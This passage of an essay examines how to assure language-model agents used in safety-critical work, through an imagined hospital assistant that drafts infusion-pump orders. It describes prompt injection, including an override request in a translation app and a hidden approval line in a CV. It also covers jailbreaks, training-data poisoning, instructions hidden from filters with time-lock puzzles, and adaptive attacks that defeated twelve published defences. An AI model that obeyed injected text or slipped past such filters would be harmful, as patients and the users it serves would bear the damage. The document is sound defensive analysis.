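# Assuring large language models for safety-critical use when attacks on them cannot be ruled out

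## Language models, attacks on them, and what assurance means

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, increasingly, operate other software. Safety-critical industries such as medicine, power and rail approve equipment on evidence that it will rarely fail dangerously, or that something else will contain the failure. Assurance is the confidence that this evidence justifies. Language models are hard to assure in this way because anyone who can get text into a model's input has some chance of changing what it does, and nobody has yet found a defence that stops every attempt.

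### From prompt to output

The prompt is the text given to the model. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large mathematical function that uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. A three-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred rounds. Engineers usually build some randomness into the pick, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

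Much of the prompt may come from someone other than the person typing. A developer who builds a product around a model writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about what the product is for and how it should behave. The product's code typically puts those instructions first, then adds any documents the task needs and the user's message, and feeds all of it to the model as one sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model doesn't keep instructions and data apart the way a well-built database does. The model only ever predicts the next token. Developers do train models to give the system prompt priority over anything in a document that looks like an order, but this produces a learned tendency, not a strict separation. When engineers say that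 a model "treats text as an instruction", they mean only that its output is much the same as if the developer had written that text.

On its own, a model produces only text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, so that its output causes actions. The prompt then also lists the tools, such as a database search or an ordering system, and the format for requests to each. When the output contains a request in that format, ordinary code reads it, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The loop creates a security risk because the tool results are text that a stranger may have written. The damage an agent can do depends on what its tools are allowed to access or change. For this reason, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*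 (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies issued in May, strongly emphasises the privileges an organisation grants.

### Three attacks that arrive as text

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user has jailbroken a model trained never to swear if they ask for a play scene about an injured sailor and the model writes swearing into his dialogue. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes users who present a request as fiction or teaching material to get unsafe medical advice.

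Prompt injection makes a model treat an attacker's text as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker is the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a harmless example in which the user of a translation app enters a request to ignore the app's instructions and give a fixed taunt as the translation. If the taunt appears, the attack has worked. It has overridden the app developer's instructions but not the model's trained refusals, since models are allowed to print a taunt.

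Injection is indirect when the text sits in a document, web page or message that the model reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model's output approves him. The candidate has never logged in to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter has done nothing unusual. NIST also describes indirect injection as an attack by a third party, which in many cases harms the user.

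Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely cited lists of software vulnerabilities, counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. *prompt injection 101*, from Blue41, a site at the university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal and injection as a method, so one attack can be both. For safety work, the classification matters less than who wrote the text. An organisation can vet its own users, log what they type and dismiss them if they misbehave, but it does not have that control over everyone who might send it a letter.

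### The same wrong dose from other causes

If a program that drafts prescriptions writes ten times the right dose, an instruction hidden in a document could be the cause, but so could several other things.

The model may have hallucinated, meaning it produced a fluent falsehood without any attacker being involved. In that case, the procedure that picks likely tokens picked a plausible but wrong dose.

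An attacker may also have poisoned the training data months earlier. Goh and colleagues cite work by Alber and co-workers in which a model was more likely to generate medically harmful text when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens. Models with poisoned training data can score as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that buys one may later mistake its bad output for an attack on the running system. Data poisoning requires access to the training data, unlike prompt injection, which requires access only to what the model reads while in use.

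Or there may be an ordinary bug, such as a conversion routine that drops a decimal point. The routine makes the same mistake every time the same figures go in, and correcting the faulty line fixes it. Prompt injection can't be fixed this way because there is no faulty line to correct.

These causes require different evidence. A trial on a few thousand ordinary letters would give a fair idea of how often the model hallucinates a dose, but very little idea of how it would respond to a letter written to make it produce a wrong one.

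### Safety, security and the chain between them

Safety means freedom from physical harm, which in the NIST definition that CISA and its partners adopt includes death, injury, illness, and damage to equipment, property and the environment. Engineers can call a system safe when some risk remains. Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Security means protecting information and systems against an adversary who wants to read, alter or disable them. A system can have either property without the other. A pump with a failing motor and no network connection may be secure but unsafe. A clinic's appointment list can leak, which is a security breach, without physically harming anyone.

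The two meet where information controls something physical. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems to bypass functional safety measures (the active devices that keep equipment from hurting people), and they name prompt injection among the risks specific to AI. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has the most useful vocabulary for tracing how a breach that starts in a document can injure someone. It defines a hazard as anything that could cause harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which somebody or something, including the environment, is exposed to a hazard. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* adds the caution that wrong information cannot injure anybody directly, but only as part of a chain of causes. For example, an opioid is a hazard, and a patient whose pump delivers it too fast is in a hazardous situation. A hidden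 line in a letter is neither, but it can start the chain of causes that leads to harm.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Scilife defines residual risk, for medical devices, as the risk that remains after control measures are in place.

A safety function is one way to break the chain of events. It is meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event, according to a definition that Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* takes from an international standard on motor drives. IEC (2022), which publishes the general standard IEC 61508, gives the example of moving equipment that carries a patient, where a valve closes and brings the equipment to a safe stop if its speed passes a set limit. The 61508 Association's *What is Functional Safety?* divides such a system into a sensor, a processor that compares the reading with a predetermined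 limit, and an actuator that carries out the response. Hazard analysis and risk assessment determine, respectively, what the function has to do and how well it has to do it, which IEC 61508 grades in four safety integrity levels.

*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide to the standard, defines a safety function as any function a system must perform to keep risk at an accepted level, whatever the purchaser calls it. Suppose a hospital lets a language model check doses and therefore gives its pharmacists less time per order. The model now performs a safety function, whether or not anybody approved it as one.

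Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system has a stated property. It is separate from the property itself, since a pump may be entirely safe even if nobody has the evidence to show it. A careful regulator would then have no grounds to approve the pump. Engineers often set out the argument in a structured document called an assurance case. The property must be stated precisely enough for evidence to settle whether the system has it. Somebody could check, and perhaps refute, the claim that "no text in a referral letter can make a pump exceed its dose limit", but "the assistant is safe" is too vague to test.

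### An invented hospital assistant

In a hypothetical hospital, the assistant is an agent built around a large language model. When an outside doctor refers a patient, the assistant reads the referral letter and the patient's records and drafts medication orders. A pharmacist approves, corrects or rejects each draft. Approved orders go over the hospital network to infusion pumps, machines that push a drug into a vein at a set rate. Every pump has built-in dose limits, which set a maximum rate for each drug, and it will not exceed them whatever order it receives. These limits are a safety function in the strict sense, but the assistant is not, at least on paper.

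Proposals in the medical literature come close to this. Goh and colleagues describe a discharge assistant that prepares medication changes and waits for a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list. The invented assistant goes one step further because its orders go to a machine. This matters because an infusion pump, on a plain reading, meets NIST's definition of operational technology, which covers any programmable device that interacts with the physical environment. CISA and its partners report that language models in critical infrastructure typically sit in business networks, well away from such equipment.

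Quite a few people can put text in front of the model:

| Text in the prompt | Who can write it | What it opens the way to |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The hospital's software supplier | Tampering by an insider or an intruder at the supplier |
| Typed requests | Doctors, nurses, anyone at an unlocked terminal | Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection |
| Referral letter and attachments | Outside clinics, and anyone able to forge or alter a letter | Indirect prompt injection |
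| Records and imported notes | Staff, other hospitals, patients who fill in forms | Indirect prompt injection, possibly long after the text went in |
| Results from a drug-information search | Whoever publishes the pages | Indirect prompt injection |

The referral letter is the worst of these. Its writer needs no password, and the hospital cannot refuse to read letters. The pharmacist may not notice anything wrong, either. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists white space, metadata and images among the places where an attacker can hide an instruction. The writer could be a patient who wants opioids, or an extortionist with no interest in any particular patient.

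The pump's limit would stop an order for a massive overdose, but the pharmacist is the last check against other harmful errors. The limit would not stop the wrong drug at an ordinary rate, or a dose that suits most adults but could kill this frail patient. It also can't help if the draft leaves out a drug the patient needs, because no order for that drug reaches the pump.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models across 12 clinical scenarios. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injection and three times without. The models recommended the unsafe or contraindicated treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with the injection and 4 of 108 without it. The team then tested three flagship models of October 2025 on one scenario,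 thalidomide for a pregnant patient, a drug that causes birth defects. With the injection, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of them recommended it without the injection.

Those figures should not be applied directly to the hospital. Lee and colleagues inserted their text into the patient's own messages before they reached the model, as malicious code in a web browser might, and a line buried in a letter may well work less often. The simulation also had no pharmacist or pump. The experiment does show that an attacker can get a specific, dangerous drug recommendation from models that behaved properly when not attacked.

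The agent guidance from six agencies tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and ordering medication is neither. A hospital that went ahead anyway would have to assume that an attacker's hidden instruction will eventually work. What could justify approving the system if some attacks on the model will succeed?

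## Can these attacks be eliminated?

If the hospital could buy a model that no letter could hijack, the pharmacist and the pump limits would only have to catch honest mistakes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever sell such a model, and the companies that build the models mostly agree. The case for doubt has four premises: a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, it is useful only if what it reads can change what it does, nobody can list or filter out every harmful input, and attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet. No single premise would be enough, because plenty of ordinary software copes with input from hostile strangers.

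### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Databases once had a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a clinic's website has a box for a patient's surname, and the site's code pastes whatever the visitor types into a command to find that patient's records. A visitor who types the right punctuation and a command of his own may get the database to run that command too, because the database engine receives a single string of characters with nothing to show which parts the developer wrote. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after a decade of break-ins and leaks, and that websites now rarely suffer from it.

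Parameterised queries are the standard fix. The developer sends the engine a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the engine works out from this command what operation to perform. The surname arrives separately, as a value to compare with the entries in the surname column. If a visitor types a whole command into the box, the engine searches for a patient with that text as a surname. This works without anyone recognising the text as malicious, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

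A parameterised query fixes the operation in advance, so the database engine can't run the surname as a command. This isn't possible with a language model, because the letter's tokens go into the same calculation as the system prompt's. Putting markers around the letter, or training the model to ignore orders between them, only makes it less likely that the model will follow one. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

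He writes that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* overstated this by calling the problem impossible to eliminate entirely. His hedge is right, and I think most engineers would agree, because his premise describes current models and somebody could invent a different kind.

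In the meantime, David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The hospital assistant fits this description well because it is allowed to draft medication orders, and the writer of a letter, who is not, can get one drafted through it. Programmers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of an attack succeeding and the damage it does.

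### The letter has to be able to change the order

An assistant that ignored the referral letter would be immune to anything hidden in it, but it would also be useless. If the letter mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft has to leave out penicillin. If the referring doctor asks the hospital to continue a drug at 5 mg, the assistant should probably draft that, even though the sentence is an instruction from outside the hospital. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same problem for agents that browse the web. They are useful because they act for users on other people's pages, but any of those pages may contain an attack.

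A second difference from the database is that the right medication order depends on the letter, whereas the engine can determine the operation before it receives the surname because the surname should not affect it. The hospital wants the letter to affect the order exactly as it would affect a competent clinician's, and nobody knows how to write that as a rule about tokens.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the confidence tricks that people play on office staff. Early attacks gave the model an order, but these attacks supply a plausible context for the action the attacker wants. OpenAI writes that detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

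Some attacks inject no instructions at all. For example, a forged letter might say that a patient weighs 90 kg when she weighs 45. A parameterised query would store the false weight, and a model with a perfect boundary between instructions and data would still use it to calculate her dose. Eliminating prompt injection would therefore leave the hospital exposed to anyone who can forge a convincing letter, as it was when pharmacists read all the letters themselves.

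### What the impossibility proofs prove

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. David C warns against relying on one, since an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase. A developer can also use a second model to classify text by its meaning, and can train the main model to refuse. Theorists have studied whether training or filtering could ever stop every attack. They mostly had jailbreaks in mind, but their results are also relevant to prompt injection, because both attacks use text to change what the model produces.

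On training, the best-known result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Training a model to behave makes α small. A prompt then works like evidence about which component is producing the text, and each sentence more typical of the ill-behaved component raises that component's weight. If each such sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by e^β on average, the attacker needs about (1/β) log(1/α) sentences to give the two components equal weight. The theorem itself gives a length of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε)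 + log 4), where ε is the gap the attacker will accept between the model's behaviour and the ill-behaved component's.

Reducing α gives the developer little protection, because the length of text an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. If α is one in 66 million and β is 6, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 400, and three sentences make them even. If the developer trains the model until α is a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only about one more sentence. The developer can also lengthen the text an attacker needs by putting standing instructions at the front of the prompt, or by generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one, but neither method stops the attack.

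Within this framework, every behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible has some prompt that will bring it out. The framework assumes that the model splits into two components that differ enough in what they write, that the ill-behaved one stays ill-behaved whatever text comes before, that nobody adjusts the model while it runs, and that the attacker's prompt can be as long as necessary. The experiments used Llama 2, a model from 2023, with specially trained copies standing in for the components, so the figures are dated. The theorem does not rule out defences that remove a behaviour altogether through training, limit prompt length, or steer the model's internal workings during use.

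Completely removing the assistant's ability to write a dangerous dose wouldn't help the hospital much, because a dose that could kill a frail patient is the correct dose for someone else, and the assistant has to remain able to write it. Limiting the length of the input might help a little, but a three-sentence attack would fit into any letter.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges text by its meaning can correctly sort every program a language model might read or write into safe and unsafe. They start from Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point out that checking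 what a program will do is hard in practice too, for example in virus scanning.

They also prove a result for text of limited length. It assumes that a user can get the model to encode its answer with any reversible scheme, and that the filter's operator doesn't know which one the user chose. Any innocent-looking answer is then the coded form of a forbidden one under some scheme. A filter that has to stop forbidden content in every possible code must therefore block everything or nothing.

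This is a serious problem for anyone trying to keep a model from leaking information to an accomplice. It is much less serious when the model sends orders to an infusion pump, because coded text does harm only if the recipient can decode it, and a coded order is not a valid order for the pump. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about decoding for a program that receives coded instructions.

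*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. Filters usually do, since one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself have to be made trustworthy. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the original version, the solver must compute r^(2^t) mod n, which is the remainder when a number r, squared t times in succession, is divided by a very large number n. Whoever made n by multiplying two primes can use those primes to compute the answer quickly. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

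Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can lock a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle inside text that looks ordinary. A model with enough time to solve the puzzle can recover the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot tell the text from innocent text. The model in their proof is specially constructed to look for puzzles and obey whatever it finds inside. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real thefts, such as the theft of over 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016. I would put less weight on that precedent than on a simpler argument that doesn't need the special model. If a model can work out something that the filter can't, an attacker has a way to hide an instruction from the filter.

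The proof doesn't cover safeguards with access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but for that result they construct the standard of harm as well as the model. They note that an output filter is trivial to build wherever harmful output is easy to recognise, and this exception may be more useful than the theorem to a hospital with pumps.

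Given these papers, a supplier can't conclude that no attack will succeed just because training has made a behaviour very rare or because a small filter checks every letter. None of the papers proves that a particular commercial model is vulnerable to a particular kind of letter.

### Twelve defences under attack

The strongest evidence about actual defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Many such evaluations reuse a fixed set of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program that ignores the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defence.

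None of the twelve held.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Number tested | Attacked tasks or requests in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Markers or extra instructions emphasise the user's task or warn against harmful output | 3 | Above 95% for each |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
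| Secret test | A hidden check, unknown to the attacker, shows whether the text has diverted the model | 2 | Every case for one, 95% for the other once the attacker knew its design |

The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who together beat the defence in every scenario they tried. On a subset where the team compared the two methods, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively 100%.

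The gap between old and new results is the most worrying part for anyone who buys a defence on its published figures. One of the specially trained models had let through 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of cases in the same setting. One of the secret tests failed against text that redefined the task so that carrying it out meant doing what the attacker wanted, without ever telling the model to abandon it. This is the same problem as with letters, whose content is supposed to affect the answer.

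The study has limits as evidence about a hospital. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how little computing power that would take. The automated attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which someone who posts a letter would not. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The failure of twelve defences doesn't prove that a thirteenth will fail, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever offers it. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that the most evaluators can do is try very hard to break the defence and fail.

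### What developers now claim

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. In its March 2026 guidance on agents, OpenAI advises developers not to rely on filtering inputs, and to design the system so that manipulation does limited damage when it works. In *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for ordinary users, it promises protections that reduce the risk. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent is immune. Anthropic's stated goal, agents that can do valuable work without significant prompt injection risk, allows for some risk to remain.

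Saying that nobody can fix the problem could help these companies avoid blame for a later accident. Their admissions still deserve some weight, because they sell agents and would gain a lot from announcing a fix if they had one.

### Better models, costlier attacks and gullible people

Developers may be able to train or build the boundary between instructions and data that current models lack. Training has a mixed record. Two of the twelve defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, trained models to tell instructions from data, but attacks broke both, mostly with text that impersonated the system prompt. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers gained meaningful robustness from a more demanding kind of training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, though only to the kinds of attack used in training. Anthropic exposes its models to injections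 in simulated web pages during training and rewards them for not complying.

A developer could also change the architecture, for example by tagging every token with its source. The tag would sit outside the text, so the writer of a letter could not forge it in the way they can imitate a system prompt. This could well defeat impersonation. It still wouldn't guarantee the separation of instructions from data that a parameterised query provides, because the tag would be one more input to the same learned function, and training would determine how tagged text affected the model's output. The contents of the tagged letter would also still need to affect the order. A more promising approach is to enforce separation outside the model, by restricting which actions can follow once it has read untrusted text.

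Another objection is that elimination is the wrong standard, because attacks are becoming rarer and harder to carry out. There is good evidence that current models are harder to hijack. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios with two added protective layers, and 3.7% of attacks succeeded without them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat found that attack success rates also fell across earlier Claude generations. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) accepts that prevention is impossible in the general case, but also that defenders are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases.

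I find this the best of the objections. Banks rely on encryption that an attacker with unlimited computing power could break, and it is still useful because no real attacker has that much. Nasr and colleagues make the same allowance, but they distinguish a computation beyond present technology from one that takes a few days on rented processors. Cryptographers can estimate how much computation it would take to break a cipher by the best known method, but nobody has a comparable estimate for attacking a language model. No successes in 129 scenarios means that those attackers failed with the attempts they had, and somebody with a better idea might need only one attempt. If attacks come to require more resources than anyone likely to write to a hospital has, the hospital could reasonably stop worrying about them, but it would need evidence about attackers as well as models.

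People can also be deceived. Pharmacists have always received forged prescriptions, and hospitals still operate. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps the refunds. OpenAI even expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

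The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and there are two reasons to be wary of it. An attacker can rehearse on his own copy of a commercial model, or through an account with the same supplier, before he sends anything to the hospital, but he can't rehearse on the hospital's pharmacist. Ten hospitals that use one model may also all fall for the same letter on the same morning, while ten pharmacists would probably react differently, and one of them might ring the clinic. Still, the comparison is right about the standard, because hospitals have never required staff whom nobody can fool and instead limit what one fooled person can do.

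### A vulnerable model and a pump that still stops

When people say that prompt injection can't be fixed, they may mean that no model is immune, that no system containing a model is immune, or that no particular harm can be prevented. These claims are very different but easy to confuse.

The four premises support the claim that no model is immune to attack, at least among models that do useful work with text from strangers. The claim is a well-supported expectation, though not a proof about every possible model. It is based on how current models work and on what happened when capable people attacked the defences, so a hospital would be reckless to assume that its model is immune.

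If a *system* is immune only when an attacker can't affect anything it produces, then a system that uses a vulnerable model's output isn't immune. Suppose the hospital scaled the assistant back until it only highlighted passages in the letter for the pharmacist. An attacker might still get it to highlight the wrong ones. Adding more filters doesn't change this, and Nasr and colleagues kept getting past combinations of them. But wrong highlighting is a much smaller problem than a wrong infusion, so the hospital can learn very little about safety from whether a system is immune in this sense.

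Even if every useful model can be made to misbehave by some text, it doesn't follow that every harm can be brought about that way. The pump enforces its maximum rate by comparing two numbers, and it never processes the letter. No wording can affect the comparison, because an engineer fixed the operation before the attacker's text arrived. A parameterised query is safe from a malicious surname for much the same reason. The Decoder reports that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" with prompt injection. That is true of a model's behaviour, but a limit on a pump is ordinary engineering. The limit can still fail because of a broken sensor or a wrongly entered number, and it gives no protection if the assistant has permission to edit it.

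The theorists allow for this kind of protection. A maximum rate falls under Ball and colleagues' exception for harm that is easy to recognise. Glukhov and colleagues write that an operator could reduce the risk by restricting a model to inputs or outputs approved in advance, though this would make the model less useful. For instance, the hospital could let the assistant choose only from a list of standard orders. An attacker could then get the assistant to choose the wrong order from the list, but not to issue an order outside it.

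Other harms are harder to rule out. Glukhov and colleagues describe attacks that assemble something forbidden from parts that are each permissible. Similarly, two medication orders that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. The hospital can block the combinations that pharmacists know about, provided that its check covers all of a patient's orders at once. An order for the wrong drug at a normal rate is harder to catch, because the check would need information about which drug the patient should have, and some of that information comes from the letter that the attacker wrote. The hospital has to rely on the model and the pharmacist to catch this error, and it will want to know how often an attack would get past both of them.

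## Why failure rates do not carry over to attackers

Engineers usually measure how often a system fails as a failure rate, which a regulator can compare with a target. The hospital would like to know what fraction of hostile letters to its assistant lead to a wrong order. Testing on a large sample of letters can produce a rate for ordinary mistakes but not for attacks, because the calculation assumes that future letters will resemble the sample, and an attacker can write one that doesn't.

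### Worn parts and wrong designs

Hardware fails partly because it wears out. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* quotes the IEC 61508 definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular pressure sensor will fail, but a manufacturer with records on ten thousand of them can estimate what share fail each year. A designer can then fit two sensors, and if each has a one in a hundred chance of not working when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that neither works is one in ten thousand.

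A systematic failure has a definite cause and stops only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the equipment. The conversion routine that drops a decimal point is an example. Running a second copy as a check would not catch the error, because both copies drop the same point. Bell, a former chair of the international working group on functional safety, calls such failures the limiting factor on safety integrity.

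Such a routine fails every time on some figures and never on others, but reliability engineers can still give it a failure rate. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) explains how they justify this. They picture all the inputs a program could receive as a space, and a fault as a region within it. The program fails whenever an input lands in that region. The failure rate reflects uncertainty about which inputs will arrive and which untried ones will cause a failure, so the program itself needn't behave randomly.

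Not everyone accepts that testing can establish a failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program with a counter that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours before failing. Industry standards also differ on the question. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, doesn't let engineers derive failure rates from its software levels.

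The debate over whether to use failure rates for software is about accidents. Even the engineers who favour these rates need inputs to arrive in some stable pattern. Attackers can disrupt that pattern, so they are a problem for both supporters and opponents of failure rates.

### What clean tests can establish

Some safety functions act only in an emergency, so engineers measure their reliability by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function fails when it is needed. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes this as the measure for low-demand functions, which have to act no more than once a year. IEC 61508 divides this probability into four bands, one for each safety integrity level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands from an annex to the standard, along with the number of demands that software should have handled without failure to qualify for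 each.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

HSE typically assumes that an operator who has to act on demand will get it wrong one time in ten, so claiming even SIL 1 for a system means claiming that it fails less often than that.

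The numbers of clean demands come from a short calculation. Suppose the software fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.01. Lowering that bound to 0.001 takes 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.0001 takes 30,000. These three bounds are the strict ends of the bands for SIL 1, 2 and 3. Here, 95% confidence means that if p were 0.001 or worse, 3,000 tests would all come up clean at most about one time in twenty.

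Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, complain that the annex gives sparse and sometimes misleading information. The conditions attached to the numbers are strict. Daniels and Tudor point out that the count goes back to zero after a failure, and after any change to the software unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results.

Even when every condition holds, testing alone can support only modest claims of reliability. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as the one for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is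 t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only one chance in ten of another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

The observer could start with a favourable opinion, but would need grounds for it. A good record with the same development method helps less than one might hope. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer had no prior opinion, the probability that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test starts. They conclude that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence,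 which better statistics can't make up for.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, although doubts about the test equipment matter more as the tests get longer. Requirements had also risen. Littlewood and Strigini mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system needed a probability of failure on demand of at most one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion demands without a failure.

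### The attacker picks the inputs

The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in the evidence, and that the tester detects every failure (Ladkin, 2015, *Statistical Assessment of SW*). An attacker violates the first assumption by studying the assistant and writing a letter based on what they learn.

The second assumption is also doubtful. Littlewood and colleagues note that a system's owner may not see every breach. If an injected line makes the assistant leave a drug out of a draft order, the order still looks normal, and whoever scores the tests may pass it.

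An attacker who chooses the inputs changes which faults matter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An engineer could sensibly leave such a fault alone, since a repair might introduce a worse one. But the 5,000-year figure reflects how rarely ordinary use produces the inputs that trigger the fault. An attacker who knows those inputs can trigger it immediately and repeatedly.

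A malicious failure is therefore a category of its own. Like a systematic failure, it relies on a weakness in the design, but somebody triggers it on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues also separate accidental weaknesses from those that somebody planted. Prompt injection uses an accidental weakness, while poisoning the training data plants one. Because an attacker who poisons the data does nearly all the work before the hospital buys the system, a failure rate per hour of use would be meaningless for that attack.

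They also doubt that a system under attack ever has a fixed pattern of inputs. Attackers drop methods that seem exhausted and invent others that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, so an attack that had no chance of occurring in January may be common by June.

### Three hundred letters

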